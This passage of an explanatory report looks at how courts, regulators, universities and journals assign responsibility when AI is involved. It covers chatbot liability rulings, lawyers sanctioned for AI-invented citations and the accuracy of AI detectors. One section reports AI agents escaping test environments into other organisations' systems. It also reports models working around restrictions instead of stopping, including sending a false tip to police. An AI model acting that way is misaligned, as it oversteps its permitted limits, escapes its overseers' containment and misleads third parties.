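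The court separately found that the provider was not liable for the wrong information about the campus. It classed the app as a service, not a product, so the provider would be liable only if it had been at fault. The court found no fault because the provider had placed prominent warnings in the app, completed the required national security assessments and used the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. The user had also not shown any actual loss. The court added that providers must take more care in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling, where mistakes can endanger people.

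Part of the contrast with *Moffatt* comes from what each company could reasonably check. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about the airline's own refund policy, which the airline could have tested in advance. The Chinese app answered questions on every subject, and the court thought that checking all of its answers was not technically feasible. This explains the ruling on the wrong campus information better than the ruling on the promise of compensation, which concerned what the provider itself would do. For the promise, plausibility may be the more important difference. Airlines do give refunds within 90 days, but few companies would offer someone 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a campus.

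### False statements about other people

Disclaimers are harder to apply in defamation cases, because the person harmed is usually not the user and may never have seen the warning. They still helped OpenAI in a case that the American radio host Mark Walters brought in Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to describe a lawsuit, and it invented an allegation against Walters. Tedone (2026) explains in *AI one year on* that the court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds: a reader in the journalist's position could not have understood the output as stating facts, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any damages.

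The ABA Journal reports that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. He found out within about an hour and a half that the allegation was false, and he never published it. The case would have been harder for OpenAI if he had believed the output and repeated it.

Walters also argued that OpenAI had been careless in releasing ChatGPT when it knew the system would invent things. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the court's answer that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Treating that knowledge as negligence would amount to strict liability. OpenAI therefore did not need to call the error unforeseeable. It had warned users that such errors would happen, and Walters had no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently.

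A German court took a stricter view of Google in May 2026. When someone searched for a publisher, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". An AI-written summary then appeared above the results and began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to other companies. The publisher denied any connection to them, and none of the web pages cited in the summary made that link.

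The Munich court, LG München I (2026), held that the summary counted as Google's own statement because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence how it worked. The court rejected Google's arguments that the company was only displaying information from other people's websites, that it should have to act only when notified of an obvious violation, and that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court also observed that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link, and that nothing in the summary warned them that it might be unreliable.

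The court also reasoned that the publisher could not sue the websites over claims they had never made. If Google also had no duty to act unless the violation was obvious, the publisher could be left without a remedy against anyone. The court closed this responsibility gap by holding Google responsible for what its AI had added.

The case was easier to win than *Walters* because the publisher wanted an order to stop the statements, not damages, and German law does not require fault for such an order. Google had already changed the summary, but *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, explains that the court saw a continuing risk because a "black box" system could produce similar claims again. The AI's unpredictability, which a company might hope to use as an excuse, was therefore a reason to grant the order. Google said it would appeal, according to Reuters'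 *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case. Google's AI summaries had named a company's perfumes alongside cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The court held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising, partly because each statement in the summaries matched a search result and linked to it. SKW Schwarz draws a rough test from the two rulings, that the further an AI's text departs from its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the company's own. Under this test, a company is more responsible when its AI is more independent, which is the opposite of what Matthias's argument about learning machines would suggest.

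The table compares how the four arguments fared in the cases about misleading or defamatory output.

| Case | The AI was a distinct actor | The output was unforeseeable | The user misused it or should have checked | A disclaimer applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* (Canada, 2024) | Rejected | Not argued | Rejected | Not proved, because the airline did not produce its terms |
| *Walters* (United States, 2025) | Not a ground for the decision | Not needed, because knowing that errors can happen is not negligence in itself | The journalist's own checking helped OpenAI | Helped OpenAI |
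| Hangzhou (China, 2025–26) | The AI is not a legal person, but its promise did not bind the provider either | The provider could not check every answer | The user could not reasonably rely on the promise | Helped the provider |
| Munich (Germany, 2026) | Rejected, because the summary was Google's own statement | Unpredictability supported the order against Google | Rejected | The summary contained no warning |

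The table also shows why companies may struggle to combine the arguments. A company that warns users about invented answers has shown that it expected some, so it can hardly call an invented answer unforeseeable. It can still argue that nobody could have predicted the particular mistake, but that may not be enough, as with the Law Commission's household robot.

### Suits still testing the defences

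In other defamation suits, the claimants say the output did real damage. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-generated statement that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the company alleges that customers left after seeing the statement online. If the company can prove this, it will have shown the kind of loss that Walters could not.

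In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck continue suing Google over false accusations, including of sexual assault, that he says came from its chatbot Bard. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge, Meghan Adams, applied ordinary defamation principles at this early stage and did not decide whether Google was liable. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased its AI against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Adams thought it too early to rule out that the chatbot could examine its own programming. But a chatbot that makes false accusations may also give a false account of its programming, so the allegation would need support from Google's records or staff.

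An organisation may argue that the user misused the AI. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that any harm resulted at least partly from misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use. These are both sides' allegations, not findings. Much depends on whether a developer should expect a distressed teenager to use a popular chatbot in ways that its terms forbid. If so, the use was foreseeable even though it broke the terms.

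Delaware could move in the opposite direction from California's AB 316, which bans blaming an autonomous AI. According to Claims Journal, state officials announced a plan in July 2026 to give legal personality to firms that run autonomously. Such a firm could be a separate legal actor, which no chatbot has yet been. A company could then try to place a risky AI in a separate firm with little money, much as companies already use subsidiaries to limit their losses.

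### When the AI's role is in dispute

In the chatbot cases, nobody seriously disputed that software had produced the words, but in disputes over automated decisions, the two sides often disagree about how much the software decided.

Stanford exaggerated the software's role when it explained why its 2020 vaccine plan left out nearly all of its resident physicians. Journalists at *MIT Technology Review* obtained details of the "very complex" algorithm and found that it was a formula that added up points for each employee, based on factors people had chosen, such as age and job. Residents scored badly because they were mostly young and had no fixed place of work to enter. The algorithm did produce the ranking, but that did not excuse its designers, who could have noticed before the first injection that the list included so few residents.

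UnitedHealth has the opposite incentive, because saying that the AI did it would come close to admitting a breach of contract. The families are suing over nH Predict, the algorithm that they say denied patients care. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the central issue is whether the company kept that promise when it allegedly used AI.

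UnitedHealth Group states in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. The coordinators pass doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, called medical directors. The company says that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict, which estimates things such as how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

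Yet the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set when they review whether a patient still needs care. If so, a physician could sign every denial while the software influenced when the patient's stay came up for review. The families would still have to show that this broke the policy's promise, and a contract that promises decisions by physicians does not obviously rule out software that helps schedule reviews.

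The court's order also cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the families' account but does not show that the algorithm made the decisions. UnitedHealth started using naviHealth's reviewers and its software at the same time, so stricter reviewers could also explain the rise.

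In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, including any that show whether the company designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgement. The court did not decide whether the software makes coverage decisions. The case had not reached trial by August, when the families filed *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) to stop the company from adding a late defence.

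Derek Mobley's lawsuit is against a vendor, Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, who applied for jobs through the software, alleges that its AI screening tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability, meaning that they screened out some groups more than others, regardless of intent. Workday has contested the suit from the start.

An employer could say that Workday's software rejected the applicant, and Workday could say that it was not the employer and did not choose whom to hire. Mobley accepts that Workday was not his employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that he instead seeks to hold Workday liable as the employers' "agent".

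In July 2024 the court let that theory go ahead. The court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). It refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that the company recruited candidates. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the employment law firm Seyfarth, says that the court acted partly to avoid loopholes in liability.

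The "agent" here is Workday, not its software. This avoids the problem the Hangzhou court faced, because a company, unlike an AI, can act for someone else and pay damages. It also means no one has to decide whether the software or a recruiter really made the decision to reject an applicant. If employers delegated the task to Workday, Workday may be liable for how it did the task, and the employers do not escape liability merely by delegating it.

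But the size of the AI's role still matters. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group. Seyfarth notes that at this stage the court gave more weight to Mobley's description of what the tools do than to Workday's evidence. The group could be very large, because Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). That figure covers every rejection, however it was made, so it does not show how many came from AI.

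Workday has also raised legal objections unrelated to who made the decisions. In January 2026 it argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, according to HR Dive. In June the judge, Rita Lin, again refused to dismiss most of the claims, as GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday's application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026) reports. Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a final ruling on the merits. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

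### The AI laboratories' own disclosures

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. In October, Anthropic also reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

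Anthropic did not disown what its models had done, although the word "unintended" could sound like a claim that the AI was a distinct actor. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which implies that preventing such actions was its job. But disclosing an incident and tightening the rules is not an admission of legal liability. In one case, a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the police objected to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report this. That complaint was about Anthropic's conduct, so it would stand however independently the model had acted.

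*The Next Web* reported in October that the European Commission had also asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. These reports do not establish that either company broke the law. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

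Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers these incidents. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. The argument seems weak for the false police tip, because the model involved, Claude Haiku 4.5, was already on sale. It looks stronger for unreleased models in closed tests.

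No regulator or court is publicly known to have reduced either company's responsibility because a model acted on its own. Under the Act's research exemption, though, a company could argue that it planned a closed test, which the Act exempts, and that the model alone took the test into the real world. The Commission could answer that the company was responsible for keeping the test closed. If the Commission accepted the company's argument, failing to contain a test would help a developer avoid the Act.

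## How do courts treat lawyers who blame AI or hide it?

Unlike Air Canada and Google, a lawyer who files an AI's words in court has almost no basis for disputing who is responsible for them, because the lawyer signs the filing and is accountable for everything in it. But what the lawyer tells the judge about the AI can change the punishment. Judges have questioned hundreds of American lawyers about citing cases that do not exist, and some of the lawyers have said AI was involved while others have denied it.

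### Where the invented cases come from

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. Legal citations follow a strict pattern, so a model that has learned from many thousands of them can produce one that looks right but matches no case. One brief in a federal appeals court cited a case that never existed, "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742 (9th Cir. 2022)". Like a real citation, it gives the names of the two sides, the volume, series and page of the law reports, the court and the year. Its details are also plausible because Merrick Garland was attorney general in 2022, people who appeal immigration decisions name the attorney general as their opponent, and the volume number is about right for that year.

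Nothing in this process checks that a case is real unless the software looks it up. Legal research products usually search a collection of real cases first and have the model write from what they find. This prevents many inventions, but the model can still misquote a real case or get its outcome wrong. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the decision about the *Eduardo* brief, the Ninth Circuit called such mistakes "inaccuracies" and inventions "fabrications". It cited tests from 2024 in which two leading legal products made one or the other in 17% and 33% of their answers. Newer models are better, but the judges thought inaccuracies could do more damage than fabrications in the long run, because finding them requires reading the case closely.

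### Why the signer is responsible

Federal appeals courts require a signature on every brief. The Ninth Circuit treats the signature as a statement that the signer has reviewed the brief and is responsible for its accuracy. A lawyer who signs and files a brief with a false citation therefore breaks the rules, however the citation got into the draft. The judges added that it generally does not matter whether the mistake came from an AI or from the lawyer's "own natural intelligence". This rule is involvement-neutral, meaning that a party has the same obligations whether or not an AI was involved.

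In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit applied the same duty to a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal research service Westlaw. He said he was unfamiliar with the program, and the court answered that lawyers should know how a tool can go wrong before they use it, even when it comes from a trusted legal supplier.

Lawyers have much more control than the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, so blaming them for cases that an AI invented is less harsh than it may seem. They can look up each case before filing, and reading the cases they cite was already part of their job.

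AI involvement does matter to one other duty, candour. Lawyers must not knowingly make false statements to a court and must correct any they have already made. A judge can punish a false citation without knowing its source, but a lawyer who lies about the source commits a second breach.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

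Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented content, and some in which a party alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. An entry may record only a warning. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it held 2,184 cases. It counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000.

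The total can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many fake citations go unnoticed. Charlotin can count a case only if a judge discusses the problem in a decision he can find, and decisions are easier to find in the United States than in most countries. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

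The database's gaps matter especially for judging whether lies work. If a lawyer persuades a judge that a fake case was a typing error, the decision will probably never enter the database, so the lawyers in it are mostly those whose denials failed.

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin credits better AI models for most of the decline. The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, but the trend is at odds with what Elrod (2026), the chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, wrote in February in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, that the problem was getting worse.

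Courts often don't establish which AI a lawyer used. Vaquill found the tool listed as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 earlier American cases and found a named tool in 34. About 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, which may help explain why so many lawyers blame a lack of time or help.

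### The excuses

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects explanations from court records. They fall roughly into four groups, and some lawyers used several at once:

- **Another person did it.** This was the most common excuse. A Florida lawyer blamed a freelance paralegal, and a lawyer in Hawaii blamed an attorney hired from New York.
- **The AI was unexpectedly unreliable.** A lawyer in South Carolina admitted to a "naïve understanding of the technology". Another in Louisiana said she had not realised that her Westlaw product used AI.
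- **The computer failed.** Lawyers in Michigan lost their internet connection shortly before a midnight deadline. A New York lawyer said that malware had affected his computer and that the cases in his filed document differed from those he had prepared.
- **The lawyer was under strain.** An Indiana lawyer cited a three-day deadline, and a lawyer in New York cited the recent death of her husband.

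Most of these explanations could be true and still leave the lawyer at fault, because they only explain why nobody checked the citations. The malware story is different because, if it were true, someone else might have changed the document after the lawyer finished it.

One lawyer in California proudly told a court that ChatGPT had written a petition for the resignation of Apple's chief executive, that no human had spent more than about fifteen minutes on it, and that it was a "legal experiment".

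A lawyer who blames a subordinate can also be accused of poor supervision. In April 2026, a federal judge fined a California lawyer $1,001, mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who filed invented citations (Bloomberg Government, *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision*, 2026).

### Lawyers who hid the AI's role

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first case to attract wide attention, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers initially stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin notes that Judge Kevin Castel punished the lawyers in 2023 partly because they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the record.

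In *People v. Crabill*, a Colorado disciplinary case from the same year, a lawyer discovered his error before a hearing but did not tell the court. According to Vaquill, he then falsely blamed a legal intern. The lie hid his own failure to check and deliberately made a junior person into something like a moral crumple zone.

Other lawyers have tried to correct their briefs without explaining what went wrong. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a post on the Washington State Bar Association blog NWSidebar, recounts that in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiff's side filed three briefs with 15 fake cases and eight fake quotations. When the fakes came to light, her lawyers gave no explanation and offered only a notice of errors if the other side sought sanctions. They also deleted fake cases but left in the legal claims those cases were supposed to support.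 Vaquill reports that the court called this a cover-up.

Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian*, gave the Fifth Circuit vague answers about the sources for a brief she signed. The court had found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in it. She first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the court asked which versions, she named several legal databases. The court searched the case summaries in those databases and found none of the false quotations. Two of the other products she named were AI tools.

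When the judges asked directly about AI, the lawyer admitted using it, but only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. Using AI to edit a brief is harmless enough to admit and hard to disprove without the lawyer's records, but editing would not explain 16 quotations that appeared in none of the sources. The judges did not believe her and concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief.

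The lawyers behind the *Eduardo* brief denied using AI. Mike Sethi signed the brief, which cited a second nonexistent case, "Lay v. Holder". His colleague William Rounds noticed both fakes while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then told the court the citations were typographical errors and asked to replace them with two real cases, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The real cases had similar names but did not support the brief's arguments.

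At the hearing, the judges asked Rounds three times whether AI could have caused the errors, and he said no each time. Minutes later, he conceded it was possible. An unlicensed law graduate had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited.

Sethi and Rounds eventually accepted that AI was probably responsible. They said they had sincerely believed the mistakes were typing errors because their firm banned AI. The Ninth Circuit rejected this explanation because no plausible typing error could have changed a case's name, volume and page all at once. It also reasoned that even if Rounds did not know a colleague had used AI, he could not have known that nobody had, and a lawyer who is unsure must say so.

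In another appeal, Sethi also corrected fake citations and accurately called them "errors". The court still found the correction inadequate because he had not disclosed that the cases were made up or how they got into the brief.

Greg Lake, an Omaha lawyer, also denied using AI when Nebraska's supreme court questioned him about fictitious cases, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, an NPR report from April 2026. He said that he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline, which is not a finding that he lied or used AI.

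### Does it pay to confess?

In *Farris*, the judges became suspicious of lawyer Steven Howe's brief partly because its file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief contained three false quotations and said that one decision had reversed a longer sentence when it had upheld it. When the court asked, Howe admitted that a staff member had used CoCounsel to write the first draft. He said he had worked on it for six hours but had failed to check it properly. The Sixth Circuit thanked him for his candour and noted that he had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice, but still punished him.

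Courts have varied widely in how they treat other lawyers who admitted their mistakes. Kusmin Amarsingh used AI in an appeal over her own claims against an airline, and the court fined her and referred her to the disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California lawyer accepted responsibility for a brief in which nearly all the quotations were false, and received what 404 Media calls a record fine. But in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, an Oregon case with two fake citations, a law firm promptly admitted the problem, and its own remedies satisfied the court.

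The table compares these outcomes with those of the lawyers who were less open.

| Case | Lawyer's response | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | Defended the fake cases and supplied fake copies | $5,000 fine, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *Crabill* (2023) | Stayed silent, then blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest replaced by probation |
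| *Couvrette* (2025–26) | Removed fake cases without explaining them | $15,500 fine, $94,704 in costs and fees, and dismissal of the client's claims |
| *Fletcher* (2026) | Gave evasive answers | $2,500 fine |
| *LNU* (2026) | Blamed typing errors and denied AI use | $2,500 fine each and six months' suspension from the court |
| *Farris* (2026) | Admitted using AI and failing to check | Removal from the case, no pay for the appeal, and referral for possible discipline |
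| *Amarsingh* (2026) | Admitted using AI | $1,000 fine and referral for possible discipline |
| *Noland* (2025) | Accepted responsibility | $10,000 fine |
| *Green Building Initiative* (2025) | Promptly admitted the problem | No further sanction |

Candour probably helps, but how much it reduces the penalty is hard to predict. Hersh evaded questions about 21 errors and paid $2,500, while Howe was open about far fewer and lost his client, his fee for the appeal and perhaps his clean record. This was partly because Howe was a publicly funded lawyer for a criminal defendant who could not afford one, which the Sixth Circuit thought made the harm worse. *Couvrette* is also a poor guide to how severely courts punish hiding AI use, because the judge dismissed the claims on evidence that the client may have helped produce the fakes.

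Dishonesty does not always bring a heavy penalty either. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge found that a former federal prosecutor had knowingly filed a brief with fabricated quotations and had not been candid. The judge thought this would normally justify serious sanctions, but gave him only a public reprimand because his career had already suffered. Lawyers at Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with another appeal from 2026 and concluded that courts agree lawyers must check AI's work but disagree on how harshly to punish those who don't.

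Judges have also been vague about how much a confession would have reduced the sanctions. Elrod wrote that Hersh would "likely" have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit said that lesser sanctions "may have been warranted" if Sethi and Rounds had disclosed the AI use in their first correction. Hersh could have saved at most $2,500, while Sethi and Rounds might have avoided a suspension, which could cost an appeals lawyer far more.

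The benefit of lying depends on the chance of exposure, as with the lettings firm. Suppose a lawyer would pay $1,000 after confessing, as Amarsingh did, and $2,500 after a failed denial, as Hersh did. Counting only the fines, confession is cheaper on average if the court has more than a 40% chance of detecting the lie. If a failed denial also brings a suspension that costs $50,000 in lost work, confession is cheaper even when that chance is 2%. Suspensions therefore encourage honesty much more than small fines do, provided lawyers expect them.

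Exposure is likely once a judge has asked about a fake case, because anyone can confirm that the case does not exist and few innocent explanations are plausible. It is less likely before anyone has noticed the case. In *LNU*, for example, the government's lawyers did not mention the fake cases in their reply. A lawyer who finds such an error first may therefore be tempted to stay quiet and hope no one else notices.

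Some lawyers do not address fake citations even after opposing lawyers point them out. Law & Crime reports that opposing lawyers told an Oregon attorney, Ghiorso, about fake citations in April 2025, but he did not address them until judges questioned him seven months later. He said that he had used AI only for an outline and that his staff had copied the citations from what looked like legitimate analysis online (ABA Journal, *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*), but even if that was true, it did not explain the delay.

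Lawyers' other duties do not depend on where an error came from, so the Ninth Circuit argued that they have nothing to gain by denying AI use. But lawyers also worry about clients, insurers and licensing bodies, and admitting AI use gives all of them evidence of carelessness. The lawyer in Hawaii paid only $100 but told 404 Media that the publicity was bad for business, a harm that a lighter fine would not remove.

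Courts could make the discount for honesty easier to predict. Oregon's courts already calculate some fines by formula. *Oregon Appeals Court Sanctions Attorney Over Fake Cites, Quotes* (Mealey's, 2025) reports a $2,000 fine for two fake citations and one fake quotation. Both that fine and the $15,500 fine in *Couvrette* match a rate of $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation. The total depends on the number of fakes, so honesty does not reduce it. A court could add a fixed reduction for lawyers who report a fake before anyone else finds it.

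### Disclosing AI use or certifying the citations

Some courts require lawyers to disclose AI use, which can help judges decide which briefs to check more closely. But the lawyers most likely to file fakes may not know that a subordinate used AI, or may have a reason to hide it. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist quoted by Michigan Public, expects these disclosures to become useless because AI is now part of so much legal software that careful lawyers would have to include one in everything they file.

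Other rules require lawyers to certify that they have checked their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Florida's supreme court began requiring filings to include a verification that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This rule applies whether or not the lawyer used AI. It is also easier to enforce, because a judge can look up the cases without needing the lawyer's chat history.

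The Fifth Circuit considered a rule that combined the two approaches. Lawyers and people representing themselves would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output for accuracy. The court asked for public comments and received thirteen. Many called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to file accurate information. The court agreed and instead posted a reminder on its website that lawyers must check their filings.

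The proposed rule would also have let a lawyer who falsely denied using AI skip certifying that anyone had checked the citations, though the ordinary duty of accuracy would still have applied. Florida's rule does not have this loophole.

In *Fletcher*, Elrod defended the Fifth Circuit's decision, arguing that existing rules were well equipped for such cases. Those rules plainly allowed the court to punish Hersh, but they hadn't stopped her from filing her brief. A certificate might have prompted her to check the cases, or she might have signed it without reading them. Pfefferkorn suggests making lawyers declare that they understand AI can make mistakes, but expects that some would sign and still file fake citations.

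The Ninth Circuit imposed both requirements on Sethi, Rounds and the other lawyers at their firm. For two years, they must state under penalty of perjury whether they used generative AI, name any tool they used and certify that every citation and quotation refers to existing authority. Disclosure may be more useful here than as a general rule, because judges already have reason to distrust the firm and a false statement could bring a perjury charge.

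Checking that a case exists is becoming easy. Hicks describes a free tool that developers can use to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on record. But this kind of lookup can't show whether a real case supports the argument. Hicks also cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on overturned decisions or gave up points that their client could have won. Such mistakes can look like ordinary bad lawyering, so a judge would struggle to disprove a lawyer's claim that no AI was involved. The judge doesn't have to disprove it if the rule concerns only whether the brief is accurate.

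## How can universities and journals judge claims about AI use?

A judge can punish a lawyer for a fake citation without finding out who invented it. A university usually has to find out who wrote an essay, because it grades students on what they can do themselves, and a student deserves no credit for an essay that an AI wrote, however good it is. Journals are somewhere in between, because their readers mostly want to know whether a paper is right, but universities also use papers to decide whom to hire.

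Universities and journals can err by believing someone who falsely denies using AI, or by punishing someone who did not use it. A university that accepted every denial would never punish an innocent student, but it would also clear every student who lied, so it needs some evidence besides the student's word.

### Hidden use and false accusations

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes a clear case of hidden AI use in its set of case summaries, *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). A university asked students to declare any use of AI when they handed in their dissertations, and one student left it off the form. The examiners had doubts and called the student to an oral examination (viva), where the student admitted using AI to help write the dissertation. The university gave it a mark of zero, and the OIA rejected the student's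 complaint.

A Dutch university made the opposite mistake. A marketing student at Groningen admitted that ChatGPT had introduced errors when he asked it to reorganise his thesis's reference list, and he produced an earlier version of the list without them. The examination board still found him guilty of fraud, because three sources cited in the main text were missing from the list and the board concluded that an AI had made them up. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that a judge at the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, searched for the three sources himself and quickly found them all. The court cleared the student, who had used AI but not in the way the board claimed.

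*Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) describes a University of Houston-Downtown student who appealed and overturned an F for supposedly AI-written assignments. A university may drop a charge simply because it cannot prove it, so winning an appeal does not always show that the accusation was false.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a New York trial court annulled a finding against Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student, without deciding who had written his essay. Turnitin, a detection service, had given the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that put the chance of AI use at 0%. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His professor then told Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and encouraged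 Newby to tell the office again that the essay was his own work.

The judge thought this email undermined the accusation. She also found that the university had denied Newby an adviser, ignored his two detector results and let the same official make the decision and rule on the appeal. The case is therefore better evidence of an unfair procedure than of a detector's mistake, although at least one of the three detectors must have been badly wrong.

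### How accurate are detectors?

Some detectors measure how predictable a text's wording is, because language models tend to choose likely words. Others learn from labelled examples to distinguish human writing from AI writing. Most produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the detector flags a text. The false positive rate is the share of human texts flagged, and the detection rate is the share of AI texts flagged.

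Writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a good test for AI detectors, because any flag is almost certainly false. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran three commercial detectors on 495 such passages by well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that a leading science journal published between 2009 and 2018. It labelled one fully AI-generated.

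Free detectors can be far worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. Six detectors wrongly flagged more than 88% of the manuscripts, while four flagged fewer than 1%. Corrections by human editors raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The manuscripts came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers.

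Detectors also wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an early test in which detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers but almost none of the essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The non-native speakers used a narrower vocabulary, which made their wording more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though AI had now been used.

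Evidence about autistic writers is weaker. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums on Reddit and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The detector dates from 2019, and the researchers could only guess which posters were autistic.

Detectors with a low false positive rate often miss a lot of AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite human abstracts and sent 400 rewrites from each to the detector Pangram. It missed 6.5% of those by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. Detectors learn the words that particular models tend to use, so they can miss text from a model that writes differently. The researchers also built 23 detectors, one for each model, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. Together, these detectors caught nearly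 every rewrite but also flagged about one in eight human abstracts, because each one wrongly flagged different abstracts. Pangram has since retired the version the researchers tested, so the current one may do better or worse on the same models.

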